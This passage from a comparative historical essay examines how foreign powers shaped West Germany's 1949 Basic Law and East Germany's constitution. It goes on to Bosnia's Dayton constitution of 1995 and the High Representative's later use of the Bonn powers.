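*Germany* (April 1949), a secret British Cabinet paper, describes the dispute in party terms, with the French and Americans "backing the Right wing and Federalist Christian Democrats" and the British backing the Social Democrats and a more centralised solution.

France wanted a loose federation because it feared a strong Germany. Clay thought of federalism in American terms, with states that ran and paid for their own affairs. Birke adds that Clay opposed public ownership of industry in any form, and suspected that the Social Democrats wanted a strong central government so that they could introduce it.

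Britain's Labour government favoured those plans. In March Robertson warned London that weakening the clause on federal legislation any further might endanger the federation's right to legislate on "the socialisation of heavy industry". Christopher Mayhew, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that the governors' text let the federation legislate on the ownership of industry only in limited cases (Hansard 1949).

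Britain had other reasons for supporting the compromise. Birke finds latent sympathy for the Social Democrats in the British files but rejects the charge of one-sided support. In Birke's view, the British mainly wanted a constitution that both large parties would defend, and thought the Social Democrats might abandon the project if the Allies pushed them further. The Cabinet paper is a candid internal document, so it is good evidence of whom Britain backed, but it does not establish why. Robertson's telegram suggests that public ownership was at least part of the reason.

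The Social Democrats needed federal revenue and federal laws for their economic and social programme. They had already given way on nearly everything else in their original programme, and another retreat would have looked like defeat. The CSU wanted to protect Bavaria's independence. Adenauer was less attached to federalism as a principle, but he had to keep the CSU and CDU together.

British officials thought Adenauer hoped the governors would win concessions that the Christian Democrats could not win in committee. They disliked his tactics, though, and may have judged them harshly. American officials told the British that Adenauer feared being accused of collaboration and would accept the Social Democrats' terms if the Allies guaranteed to approve them.

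### The crisis and the deal

A committee drawn from every party except the Communists considered the Allied objections and barely changed the disputed clauses. Robertson wrote to Clay on 19 March that Britain would not join in any further pressure on the Germans. Clay was furious and complained that the German proposals would create a state "more centralised than that under Hitler". When Allied and German representatives met on 25 March, the French officer declared the discussion over before it had begun.

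The foreign ministers took up the dispute in Washington in early April. The American diplomat George Kennan had just advised the State Department to accept the German proposals so as not to lose the Social Democrats. France now cared more about the new Atlantic alliance than about keeping Germany weak, and its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, wanted better relations with the Germans. On 8 April the ministers agreed to give "sympathetic consideration" to any arrangement that left both the federation and the states financially independent and strong enough for their tasks. They also agreed to consider letting the federation give grants to the states for education, health and welfare.

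The Germans did not hear of this for two weeks. An earlier message from Washington, dated 5 April, had told them to take due account of the governors' recommendations, and many concluded that the Allies were standing firm. The ministers had left the timing of the softer message to the governors, and Clay held it back because he thought it would give the Social Democrats a victory. On 14 April Robertson, who hoped to strengthen the party's moderates, gave Schmid and another Social Democrat, Walter Menzel, what he called "pretty clear hints" of its contents.

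Six days later the Social Democrats' leader, Kurt Schumacher, got a party conference in Hanover to reject the Allied demands. The Allies had decided to give way before the conference met, and two of the party's negotiators already knew roughly what was coming. But when the governors delivered the softer message on 22 April, on orders from Washington, Schumacher's defiance seemed to have worked. In that summer's election campaign, Adenauer said that the Allies had made their decision before the conference and that the negotiators had known roughly what to expect. Schumacher called him a liar, but Birke's account of the files supports Adenauer.

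The governors and the German delegation settled the dispute in Frankfurt on 25 April. The federation could legislate where legal or economic unity required it. It could help poor states with its own money and with money from taxes that belonged to the states. Robertson reported that, because of translation problems, the Germans took a little while to realise "that they were getting what they wanted".

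The Americans and French had made the largest concessions. The Social Democrats had also compromised, since the new text separated federal and state revenue sources more clearly and left the states to administer their own taxes. Robertson told reporters that both German parties had made concessions, according to Papers Past's *Agreement on Form of West German State*.

The British liaison officer, R. A. A. Chaput de Saintonge, concluded that Clay's inflexibility had produced a less federal constitution than the Allies could have had in February. This is open to doubt. Federal grants strengthened the centre, but the states gained a larger part in tax administration. He was also defending the policy the British had recommended from the start.

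The Germans did well largely because the Allies disagreed among themselves. The liaison office had reported months earlier that Schmid and other delegates meant to make the Allies choose between the German text and no government. The gamble was reasonable because Washington and London needed a West German state, and Robertson's refusal to join an ultimatum made it safer.

### Approval under the Occupation Statute

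The Council passed the Basic Law on 8 May 1949 by 53 votes to 12, and the governors approved it four days later. German History in Documents and Images' *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (1949) lists their reservations. Berlin could send a few representatives to the federal parliament, but they could not vote and the federation could not govern the city. The federal government needed Allied permission to use its emergency powers over the police. State boundaries could not change before a peace treaty, except in the south-west. The governors also said they would interpret the clause on legal and economic unity according to the English formula agreed on 25 April.

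Ten of the eleven state parliaments then ratified the text. Bavaria's parliament rejected it but acknowledged that it would still apply there. The Basic Law came into force on 23 May.

The governors approved the Basic Law and proclaimed the Occupation Statute on the same day, and the statute took precedence. Under its terms (CVCE, *Text of the Occupation Statute of Germany*, 1949), the Allies kept control of foreign affairs, disarmament, foreign trade and several other fields. They could also resume full authority if they thought this essential to security or to preserving democratic government. Ordinary laws took effect after 21 days unless the Allies objected, but any amendment to the Basic Law needed their express approval. The three powers had agreed in Washington that this approval had to be unanimous, so each had a veto.

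The Allies' right to resume full authority resembled the American right of intervention in Cuba, and it might have tempted German parties in the same way. It differed in that the Allies promised to review the Occupation Statute within eighteen months with a view to giving the Germans more power, and kept the right out of the constitution. When the right ended on 5 May 1955, no German legislature had to amend the Basic Law to remove it.

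### What the Germans chose for themselves

The Allies had asked for democracy, federalism and rights in general terms, and the Germans would probably have included all three anyway. Kadelbach finds evidence of attempted Allied intervention only on federalism, and traces much of the rest to older German constitutions or to what had gone wrong under them. The main warning was the Weimar constitution of 1919. Under it, voters elected a powerful president, who from 1930 appointed chancellors without a majority in parliament and let them govern by emergency decree. Parties could also bring down a government even when they could not have formed one together.

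The constructive vote of no confidence deals with this last problem. Under article 67, the Bundestag, the lower house, can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of its members. Extremists of left and right, who would never agree on a candidate, therefore cannot combine just to remove a chancellor. The rule was in the Herrenchiemsee draft, and the Allies did not require it. The Bundestag used it in 1982 to replace Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl. The drafters also made the president a largely ceremonial figure whom voters do not elect directly.

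British officials were uneasy about some of these choices. The commentary attached to the Military Governors' objections noted a "curious distrust of the people" and a risk that leading civil servants would become an oligarchy. But it attributed the distrust to recent German experience and recommended no change. The Germans knew better than their supervisors what had failed in 1933, and the Allies were wise to leave these provisions unchanged.

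Article 79(3) also came from the German drafters. It forbids any amendment that would abolish the division into states, the states' participation in lawmaking, or the principles of articles 1 and 20, which cover human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The Herrenchiemsee draft had already banned amendments that would abolish the free and democratic order. MacArthur had removed a comparable ban from the American draft for Japan, so the German drafters restricted future amendments more than the Americans did in Japan. Article 79(3) also made federalism, the main Allied demand, permanent.

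The origins of the Federal Constitutional Court are more mixed. The Letter of Advice required judges who could review federal laws and settle disputes between the federation and the states, and Kadelbach accepts that American wishes played a part. But the Germans had already planned such a court, and it differs markedly from the US Supreme Court. It is a separate court for constitutional questions, whereas the US Supreme Court is also the highest court for ordinary federal cases.

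### What became of the Allied clauses

Germany has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times, while Japan has never amended its constitution. Amending the Basic Law requires two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, but no referendum, so German politicians who agreed among themselves could revise what the Allies had asked for. The Frankfurt Documents would have required two-thirds of the states to ratify each change.

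West German politicians later departed furthest from the Allied conditions in finance. The framers had treated the division of taxes as temporary and set a deadline for a permanent one, but parliament postponed the deadline twice. In December 1955, seven months after the Occupation Statute ended, an amendment turned income and corporation tax into shared taxes and made equalisation between rich and poor states compulsory. In 1969 a coalition of the two large parties made the turnover tax a shared tax too. It also created "joint tasks", under which the federation helps to plan and pay for work that belongs to the states, such as regional development. Under the Letter of Advice, the federation was supposed to spend money only on its own responsibilities. The state governments in the Bundesrat agreed to both reforms, so it is hard to argue that the centre simply took their independence away.

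The limit on federal legislation lost its force without an amendment. In 1953 the Constitutional Court largely let the federal parliament decide whether a uniform law was needed. Birke notes that the clause on legal and economic unity, meant as a check on the federation, became a justification for more federal regulation. Parliament tightened the test in 1994 and relaxed it for many subjects in 2006.

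The reservations lapsed one by one. Three south-western states merged into Baden-Württemberg in 1952. The Allies kept emergency rights to protect their troops when the Occupation Statute ended, but these expired after Germany adopted its own emergency powers in 1968. Berlin's special status lasted until 1990.

The Allies left the Basic Law without any provision for an army. When they later wanted West German troops to help defend against the Soviet Union, the Germans amended the text in 1954 and 1956. Japan, by contrast, rearmed without amending Article 9 of its constitution.

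The broad federal structure survived. The Bundesrat still represents the state governments, the states still administer most federal laws, and their tax offices still collect income tax. These features had a long history in Germany. The Allied demands that went against German practice, on separate finances and on officials in parliament, either failed in 1949 or did not last. This fits the theory that a rule lasts when the groups able to change it prefer to keep it. The Germans would probably have kept a federal system anyway, so we can learn little about Allied influence from its survival.

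### How a provisional text became permanent

The framers left two ways to reunify the country. Under article 23, other parts of Germany could join the federation and come under the Basic Law. Under article 146, the Basic Law would lapse when the German people freely adopted a new constitution.

On 23 August 1990 East Germany's first freely elected parliament voted to take the quicker route and join under article 23, and the Basic Law took effect there on 3 October. The treaty between the two German states deleted article 23, since no other part of Germany was left to join, and reworded the preamble. In a separate treaty, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union gave up their remaining rights over Germany.

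Critics argued that unification was the time to hold the popular vote that Germans had not had in 1949. Supporters of article 23 answered that the Basic Law had proved itself and that the chance to unify might not last. A parliamentary commission later considered reforms, which led to modest amendments in 1994, but it did not propose a new constitution, and no referendum followed. Article 146 is still in the text, so Germans could in principle replace the Basic Law. They have chosen to keep it, although its drafters meant it to be temporary and voters have never directly approved it.

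### The East German constitution of 1949

Drafters in Soviet-occupied Germany wrote a separate constitution in the same months. The comparison is useful because the two halves of the country shared a legal tradition, defeat in the war and the memory of Weimar, but had different occupiers.

The ruling Socialist Unity Party had published a draft in 1946, which the People's Council revised. In *Verfassung DDR Einleitung*, the East German politician Steinhoff (1949) recounts that the Council unanimously approved the draft and opened it to public discussion. He says its constitutional committee met again in February 1949 to consider the results. On 19 March the Council adopted an improved version, again unanimously, and on 30 May the People's Congress confirmed it. Steinhoff presents the process as a movement for German unity that western politicians such as Schumacher opposed.

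The authorities had held the election for the Congress that month with a single list of candidates, which voters could only accept or reject. According to the official results, about two-thirds accepted it. In September the party's leaders went to Moscow for approval to form a government, and the constitution took effect on 7 October.

On paper, East Germany's 1949 constitution resembled a western one. It borrowed heavily from Weimar, listed the usual civil rights and provided for states with their own chamber in parliament. But it set up no independent court that could strike down laws, and article 6 made "boycott agitation" a crime, which prosecutors used against opponents of the government. In 1952 the government replaced the states with administrative districts, although the constitution still provided for states. In West Germany, the Constitutional Court and the state governments could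 have stopped such a change.

The Bonn drafters could refuse an Allied demand, appeal from one occupier to another and vote against the final text, as twelve of them did. The East German drafters had only one occupier and one ruling party, which depended on that occupier. Their unanimous votes are therefore poor evidence of consent. In 1968 East Germans approved by referendum a new constitution that wrote the party's leading role into law, but that result is not much better evidence, because nobody could campaign against it.

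The comparison is imperfect because West Germany was much larger and received Marshall aid, while the Soviet Union took heavy reparations from its zone. The two states would probably have developed differently even under identical constitutions. But the comparison does show that a democratic constitution achieves little when an outside army protects those who violate it. Soviet troops put down an uprising in East Germany in June 1953. In autumn 1989 they stayed in their barracks, and the ruling party lost power within weeks.

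## Bosnia 1995: a constitution negotiated at an American air base

The constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina is Annex 4 of the agreement that ended the country's war of 1992–95. American and European lawyers wrote the drafts. The leaders who had fought or sponsored the war bargained over them in November 1995 at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base near Dayton, Ohio. The foreigners also brokered the talks, and unlike the Americans in Tokyo, they needed the agreement of local leaders who had armies.

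Bosnia had been one of Yugoslavia's six republics. None of its three main peoples, the mostly Muslim Bosniaks, the Orthodox Serbs and the Catholic Croats, formed a majority. When it declared independence in March 1992, Serb nationalists proclaimed a state of their own, Republika Srpska, with support from Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia. Croat nationalists close to Franjo Tudjman's government in Croatia set up another. About 100,000 people died in the war. In July 1995 Serb forces massacred thousands of Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica, a town under United Nations protection. NATO bombing and a joint Croat and Bosniak offensive then pushed the Serbs back, and the United States led efforts to reach a settlement.

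### What the drafters inherited

Foreign mediators had been proposing constitutions for Bosnia since before the fighting began. Laura Wise, in the British Academy's *Case Study / Bosnia-Herzegovina*, traces the main ideas from one plan to the next. The plan of March 1992 would have divided the state into three units "based on national principles", though it also included a directly elected chamber of citizens. The Vance–Owen plan of 1993, named after an American and a British mediator, proposed a nine-member presidency, with three members from each national group, and a veto on matters of vital concern to any group. These rules were meant to last only until elections and a new constitution. The Bosnian Serb assembly rejected the plan.

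An agreement and a proposal in 1994 settled the broad shape of the country. In Washington, Bosniaks and Croats ended their separate war and joined their territory in a Federation. The Contact Group, through which the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Russia coordinated policy, then proposed giving the Federation 51 per cent of Bosnia and the Serbs 49 per cent.

Some of Dayton's ethnic power-sharing came from Yugoslavia, whose 1974 constitution had a collective presidency of eight, one member for each republic and autonomous province. Bosnian politicians were used to the idea that office should rotate among peoples, and the foreign mediators accepted it early and kept building on it. At Dayton, the ethnic vetoes that Vance and Owen had proposed as a temporary measure became permanent.

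### Principles written on an aeroplane

Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator, spent the autumn of 1995 flying between Balkan capitals. His legal adviser, Roberts Owen, thought the parties should start by accepting a few simple statements. In the US State Department's *Richard Holbrooke, Roberts Owen Interview* (1996), Owen recalled writing them in longhand on the plane, "right off the top of my head". Under these statements, Bosnia would remain one country within its existing borders, with two parts. The parties accepted a version at Geneva on 8 September and a second set of principles in New York on 26 September.

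The Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegović, argued past midnight in Ankara against the name Republika Srpska, but lost. Milošević fought hardest for a clause letting each half of Bosnia form "special parallel relationships" with neighbouring countries. The Americans suspected that he saw this as a path to secession and asked him to promise not to press the Bosnian Serbs to secede. He refused, on the grounds that doing so would be dishonourable and he would never do it. Bosnia's foreign minister, Muhamed Šaćirbey, then obtained wording that required such relationships to respect Bosnia's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and both provisions are in the constitution.

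By mid-September the Serbs were losing ground quickly, and the Americans could have demanded a weaker Serb half, or none. Holbrooke said Washington never considered this. Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, had negotiated the Contact Group plan himself and did not want to reopen it. There were better reasons too. Holbrooke's team expected the capture of Banja Luka, the largest Serb-held city, to create another 200,000 refugees, and Croat and Bosniak troops had begun to fight each other over captured towns. Still, Holbrooke told the interviewers he wondered every day whether stopping the offensive had been a mistake.

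The September principles were what Elster calls upstream constraints. They also bound the foreign drafters, because the mediators had promised the parties that the final text would follow those principles.

### Who wrote Annex 4

The most detailed account is *The Dayton Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina* by James O'Brien, an American government lawyer who took part in the negotiations. He partly defends his own side's work but is frank about its faults.

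American lawyers outlined a peace agreement in late August. They borrowed from the Washington Agreement and from a draft that mediators had negotiated in 1993 aboard a British aircraft carrier. By the end of the first week of October they had a fuller text that included the core of a constitution. European lawyers worked separately and brought their proposals to Washington in the week before the talks. The two teams merged their drafts there, mostly over the final weekend, and the conference opened on 1 November.

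At Dayton, foreign lawyers wrote each part of the agreement, and senior Contact Group officials approved it before the parties saw it. Holbrooke chaired the talks with Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister who represented the European Union, but the Americans controlled the drafting and decided when to hand over each text. For most of the conference, the delegations made proposals to the mediators rather than to each other, and did not know whether the mediators had passed a proposal on or how a rival had reacted to it. The constitution received little attention until the last week.

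The State Department had many Balkan specialists, but Riga and Kennedy (2013), in *To Build a Notion*, find that its human rights lawyers supplied the expertise that mattered before Dayton. As a result, officials treated rebuilding a divided country as a general problem with a standard solution. Riga and Kennedy call this finding tentative because many of the files remain secret. The story of the aeroplane fits it, but the finished constitution does not look like a standard solution. Lawyers from the region wanted a strong presidency on Yugoslav lines, while the Europeans wanted a prime minister and cabinet, and the result is much closer to the regional lawyers' position.

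The Bosnian Serbs and Bosnian Croats hardly spoke for themselves. The international war crimes tribunal had indicted the Bosnian Serb leaders, Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, and the Americans refused to negotiate with them. In late August the head of the Serbian Orthodox Church had arranged for Milošević to represent the Bosnian Serbs. Milošević wanted an end to economic sanctions on his own country and took little interest in how Bosnia would govern itself. The Croatian government represented the Bosnian Croats. Bosnian Serbs and Croats attended some sessions, but the mediators excluded them whenever their patrons asked. According to a participant's recollection in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), Milošević made the final deal with Holbrooke, and many of the Serb delegates saw it as a sellout.

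No assembly debated the constitution before it took effect, and no referendum followed. It came into force when the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia signed the peace agreement in Paris on 14 December 1995. O'Brien writes that the mediators were uneasy about this, but parties had escaped from earlier plans by insisting on consulting people at home. The parliaments of both halves of Bosnia did approve the text, but only after the mediators had warned the leaders to make sure they could deliver that approval. Like the Cuban convention's vote for the Platt Amendment, these votes are weak evidence of support. The British Academy study adds that the peace talks mostly left out women, displaced people, Roma and Jews.

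### How the state works

The *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina* divides the country into two Entities: the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, which Bosniaks and Croats share, and Republika Srpska. It names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and refers to everyone else as "Others". The Office of the High Representative, an international body that oversees the civilian side of the peace, publishes the text.

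The central institutions are responsible for ten subjects, including foreign policy, customs, immigration and air traffic control. The Entities have all other powers, and in 1995 they kept their armies. The Federation pays two-thirds of the central budget and Republika Srpska one-third, unless parliament finds other revenue. In *The Constitution of Bosnia-Herzegovina*, the American law professor Fred Morrison wrote that this arrangement made the Articles of Confederation, the loose union that preceded the US Constitution, look centralised.

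A three-member presidency heads the state. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. The three try to agree, but if they cannot, two of them may decide. The outvoted member then has three days to declare that the decision destroys a vital interest of his or her Entity. A Serb member's objection goes to the parliament of Republika Srpska, a Bosniak member's to the Bosniak delegates in the Federation's upper house, and a Croat member's to the Croat delegates there. If two-thirds of those voting on the objection support it within ten days, the decision does not take effect.

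Parliament has two chambers, and both must approve every law. Voters directly elect the 42 members of the House of Representatives, 28 from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. Politicians in the Entity parliaments choose the members of the House of Peoples, which has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs.

There are several ways for a minority to stop a law:

- In either chamber, a law fails if two-thirds of the members from one Entity vote against it. In the House of Representatives, ten members from Republika Srpska can therefore defeat the other 32.
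- In the House of Peoples, three of a people's five delegates can declare that a bill destroys a vital interest of that people. The bill then needs a majority among the delegates of each people separately. As Morrison remarks, a group that has just called a bill destructive is unlikely to vote for it. If another group disputes the declaration, the Constitutional Court may check only whether the group followed the procedure.
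- The House of Peoples cannot meet without at least three delegates from each people, so three absences are enough to stop its work.

The constitution defers much less to local politicians on rights. The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with its own court in Strasbourg, applies directly in Bosnia and has priority over all other law. No amendment may reduce the rights in the constitution. Of the Constitutional Court's nine judges, the Federation chooses four, Republika Srpska two, and the president of the Strasbourg court three, who may not be citizens of Bosnia or a neighbouring country. If the local judges split along ethnic lines, the foreign judges can decide the case. The International Monetary Fund was also to appoint a foreigner as the first governor of the central bank. Morrison thought this reliance on foreigners showed how little the parties trusted one another.

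### What the wartime leaders secured

According to O'Brien, the nationalist parties wanted to turn the power they had won in the war into political office. Individual negotiators had particular jobs in mind and tried to shape them to suit themselves. Purely personal interest seems to have mattered rather more at Dayton than in Elster's account of constitution-making, which treated it as fairly marginal.

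The parties agreed from the start on a multi-member presidency. They also insisted on ethnic vetoes and closely watched how many posts each group would receive. In the last days of the talks, they demanded the House of Peoples. Because Entity politicians would choose its members, the dominant parties could expect to control the chamber regardless of what voters thought of them.

The rule tying each seat in the presidency to one Entity came from a meeting of the three delegations, one of the few occasions when the Bosnian Serbs spoke for themselves. It excludes Serbs who live in the Federation, and Bosniaks and Croats who live in Republika Srpska, from the presidency. The Bosnian Croat leaders had a reason to accept the rule because they thought Croats from Republika Srpska were less nationalistic and might elect a moderate. Leaders who had been at war with each other for much of the previous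 four years could cooperate to protect themselves from competition within their own groups.

The parties disagreed about the powers of the central government, and each side's position reflected the share of power it expected to have. The Bosniaks wanted a strong centre because they expected to have a majority there. The Serbs, with Croat support, wanted to govern without interference in the areas they already held. Serb negotiators would not accept the word "government" for the central executive, so the constitution has a Council of Ministers with a chair instead of a prime minister.

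The vetoes also had a better justification than politicians' ambitions, because a group that could block hostile laws had less reason to go on fighting. This argument, which fits the theory of self-enforcing constitutions, supports some protection for each people, but it gives much less support to rules that let party leaders pick the members of a chamber or exclude their rivals from an election.

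### What the outsiders refused and added

The nationalist parties asked that the largest party in each ethnic group choose that group's member of the presidency. This would have shut out parties that rejected ethnic labels and allowed the nationalists to keep the presidency among themselves. The mediators refused and insisted on direct elections, arguing that a text negotiated under international auspices had to establish a democracy. O'Brien notes that the parties did not raise their more extreme demands in front of their own foreign advisers, which suggests they knew the demands would look bad.

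This is as clear a case as any in the five countries of outsiders correcting a rule that local leaders wanted for their own benefit. The foreign governments gained little by refusing it. But the correction was limited, because voters could still choose only among candidates who belonged to the required ethnic group and came from the required Entity.

The outsiders also barred fugitives wanted by the war crimes tribunal from public office, and they had the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe run the first elections instead of the parties. The Serbs objected to the organization's role until late in the talks.

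The parties agreed to long lists of rights almost faster than the lawyers could write them, but they resisted giving anyone the power to enforce those rights inside the Entities. The final text nevertheless let people appeal from Entity courts to the Constitutional Court, and a separate annex created a human rights tribunal with eight foreigners among its fourteen members. O'Brien offers two explanations for why the parties accepted this. Milošević and the Croatian government wanted peace and would not risk it to protect their clients' autonomy. The mediators had also written the obligations in the technical language of European law, and nobody wanted to be seen rejecting European standards. The short sentences that gave the Convention priority over all other law were "little noticed".

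Other accounts conflict with parts of O'Brien's. He presents the Constitutional Court as something the mediators could not have obtained in September, when the principles provided only for arbitration between the Entities. But *A Constitution of the People and How to Achieve It*, a book comparing constitution-making in Bosnia and Britain, lists a constitutional court among the institutions that the parties accepted in New York that month. O'Brien also attributes the arbitration clause to the Serbs, whereas Owen recalled in the US State Department interview that Milošević did not want it and the Americans insisted. The mediators probably did strengthen the courts at Dayton, but the parties had probably accepted more in September than O'Brien suggests.

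A clause that the negotiators had not noticed could restrain leaders only after judges or foreign officials made it known, because citizens cannot defend a rule they do not know about. The constitution also guaranteed equality without discrimination while reserving the presidency for three peoples, a contradiction that courts later had to address.

### What the outsiders wanted

O'Brien writes that the war had strained relations between the United States and its European allies, and that the foreign governments were tired of it and wanted Bosnia off the front pages. They sought a final settlement rather than another stage in a process. Ivan Simonovic, legal adviser to the Croatian delegation, gives a similar account in *Could and Should Have We Done Better in Dayton* (2005). He writes that everyone at the talks, including the Contact Group, wanted to end the war but also promoted their own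 interests.

In August the Americans had decided to propose only terms that the Bosniaks would accept, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise undercut them.

The foreign governments had also initially limited their military mission in Bosnia to one year. O'Brien calls the deadline arbitrary, but it had a large effect on the constitution. Without troops, foreign officials could not have stopped the wartime factions from returning to war or getting what they wanted by other means. The mediators therefore thought they would never again have as much influence as they had at Dayton, which was a reason to settle everything there. They only briefly discussed the alternatives of an interim arrangement, a few simple governing principles, or an extension of the Federation to the whole country. The warring parties also wanted a permanent text, because it would lock in their gains.

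Bosnians and the outside powers both had an interest in ending the war quickly, but their interests diverged over what came afterwards. A government that expects its soldiers to leave within a year has little reason to care whether a parliament with this many vetoes can pass laws in ten years.

### O'Brien and the critics

O'Brien argues that the mediators may have produced a more democratic constitution than Bosnians could have written themselves by the end of the war, and certainly a more durable one. The direct elections and the courts support the claim that it is more democratic. As for durability, the constitution is still in force, while none of the earlier plans for the whole country ever took effect.

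Williams and Ramelli (2026) are much more critical in *Crafting Peace Under Duress*. They trace Bosnia's present crisis, in which politicians threaten secession and defy state institutions, to a constitution designed to end a war rather than to sustain democratic government. In their account, the pressure of the talks made constitutional design secondary to military enforcement, and the drafters took the constitution's vetoes and ethnic power-sharing from an inherently undemocratic Yugoslav model. They propose curbing the vetoes, tying reform to civic rights and European Union membership, and replacing international supervision with legitimate government by Bosnians. Williams and Beta (2025), in *Negotiating Peace Under Fire*, similarly describe the constitution as more of a ceasefire mechanism than a blueprint for government.

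Paul Williams was also at Dayton, as a legal adviser to the Bosnian delegation. That delegation wanted a stronger central government, so his criticism of the vetoes continues an argument his side lost in 1995. But Simonovic, who worked for a government on the other side of that argument, also thinks the foreign powers should have pressed the regional leaders to accept a more workable constitution.

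The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because O'Brien compares the text with what Bosnians could have agreed in November 1995, while Williams and Ramelli compare it with what a functioning democracy needs. O'Brien himself writes that the agreement "bought off wartime leaders, and the constitution was the price tag". But his comparison favors the mediators more than it first appears to, because "Bosnians" here means the nationalist leaders and their patrons, the only people with whom the mediators had chosen to negotiate. The mediators had little choice if they wanted the armies to stop, but Dayton is therefore poor evidence of what a more representative group of Bosnians would have written.

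The critics would have made peace first and written the constitution later, with wider participation. O'Brien replies that the nationalists would have been just as strong a few years later, and the foreigners weaker. He is probably right that the rights clauses would not have survived such a delay. His reply is less convincing as a defence of permanent vetoes, since Vance and Owen had already proposed temporary ones. The Serbs rejected that plan in 1993, when they were winning the war, but they were no longer winning by late 1995.

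The drafters set time limits mostly on foreign roles. The central bank governor appointed by the IMF would serve for six years. After five years, parliament could change how the three foreign judges were selected, and control of the human rights tribunal was due to pass to Bosnia at about the same time. The vetoes have no end date, and removing them takes a constitutional amendment. That needs two-thirds of those voting in the House of Representatives and the consent of the House of Peoples, where three delegates from any one people can block it.

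## Bosnia since 1995: foreign oversight, court rulings and failed reform

The negotiators at Dayton expected foreign troops to leave within a year, and they gave the High Representative, the official in charge of the civilian side of the peace, very little power. The troops stayed longer, and from late 1997 the High Representative imposed laws and dismissed elected politicians. The office was still open in December 2026, though the governments supporting it could no longer agree on who should run it.

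### How the High Representative gained power

Under Annex 10 of the peace agreement, the High Representative was to monitor the settlement, coordinate the civilian agencies and help the parties resolve difficulties. The office had no authority over the NATO-led force, which had about 60,000 soldiers in early 1996. Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, could report obstruction and try to persuade those responsible, but he could not overrule them. Two years after the war, Bosnia still had no agreed flag, citizenship law or banknotes.

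Annex 10 also made the High Representative the "final authority in theater" on interpreting the civilian parts of the agreement. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of about 55 governments and organisations that oversees the settlement, met in Bonn and welcomed the intention of Bildt's successor, Carlos Westendorp, to treat this authority as a power to make binding decisions. Under these "Bonn powers", he could impose interim measures where Bosnian leaders failed to agree, and act against officials who stayed away from meetings or broke their commitments under the peace agreement.

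Lawyers have disputed this reading ever since. A power to interpret an agreement does not obviously include a power to legislate under it. The Council was also not a party to the treaty, so it could hardly enlarge the powers the treaty granted. Defenders answer that the UN Security Council supported the Bonn conclusions that same month, and that Bosnian authorities published and applied the decisions. The second point is less persuasive because officials who refused to comply risked losing their jobs.

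Westendorp imposed a citizenship law within a week of the Bonn meeting and a flag the following February. He also introduced common licence plates. Earlier plates had shown which part of the country a car came from, and many people were afraid to drive across the old front line. The new plates used only letters that the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets share. Later decisions created a state border service and a state court, and rewrote the property laws so that refugees could reclaim their homes. Claimants had recovered about 200,000 homes by the mid-2000s.

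High Representatives dismissed some of the country's most senior politicians. In March 1999 Westendorp removed the president of Republika Srpska, Nikola Poplašen, who had tried to get rid of Milorad Dodik, the prime minister western governments preferred. In 2001 Wolfgang Petritsch dismissed the Croat member of the presidency, Ante Jelavić, whose party had just declared Croat self-government. Paddy Ashdown, a British politician who held the post from 2002 to 2006, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials on a single day in June 2004 because the authorities had failed to arrest Radovan Karadžić. High Representatives have issued more than 900 decisions, roughly half of them under Ashdown, and have removed nearly 200 people from office. The total number of decisions includes minor amendments and the lifting of earlier bans, so it exaggerates the amount of lawmaking.

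### To whom the office answers

The Council's Steering Board selects the High Representative and gives political guidance. The Board's members include the United States, the main western European governments and the European Union. The High Representative also reports to the UN Security Council. Neither Bosnian voters nor their parliament can remove the High Representative.

Courts have been able to review only some of the High Representative's decisions. In 2000 Bosnia's Constitutional Court held that it could review a law he had imposed, because the law took effect as if parliament had passed it. Officials he dismissed had no such remedy. When the court ruled in 2006 that Bosnia had violated two officials' right to an effective remedy, High Representative Christian Schwarz-Schilling forbade any domestic body to review dismissals. Twenty-six dismissed officials had already applied to the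 European Court of Human Rights in 2004 and 2005. That court rejected their case in 2007, ruling that Bosnia was not responsible for the dismissals because the High Representative was using authority delegated by the United Nations.

An official could therefore lose a job and a political career by one foreigner's decision, with nowhere to appeal. Rousseau's lawgiver was supposed to draft laws without ruling the people subject to them, whereas the High Representative could write a law, put it into force and dismiss those who resisted it.

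### Do the powers keep the state working?

Supporters of the Bonn powers argue that party leaders who profit from a divided country can use the constitution's vetoes to stop most laws, so some other authority has to break the deadlock if citizens are to have usable passports, courts and property rights. The licence plates are a good example, because nationalist parties had refused to provide them and ordinary people in both Entities gained from them.

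The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, made the opposing argument in a 2005 opinion. It accepted that the powers had helped after the war, but warned that local politicians had no incentive to make painful compromises if they knew the High Representative could impose the law anyway. Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin had gone further in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), comparing the office to British rule in India. They argued that foreigners were setting Bosnia's political agenda and punishing those who disagreed, and that this kept Bosnians from learning to govern themselves.

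Invented figures illustrate the incentive problem. Suppose a law is worth 10 points to each of two party leaders, but a leader who agrees to it in public loses 4 points because rivals will call it a betrayal. If only parliament can pass the law, a leader who agrees gains 6 and one who refuses gains nothing, so both have reason to agree. If the High Representative will impose the law after a deadlock, a leader who refuses gets the full 10. Both then refuse, and the High Representative takes the blame. Cuba's intervention clause had likewise made it less damaging to refuse a compromise.

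But this reasoning holds only if the leaders want the law. If it is worth nothing to them, they will refuse to pass it whether or not a High Representative exists, and without one it will not be enacted. The critics are therefore right about laws that leaders privately favour but do not want to defend, and the defenders are right about laws that would weaken the leaders.

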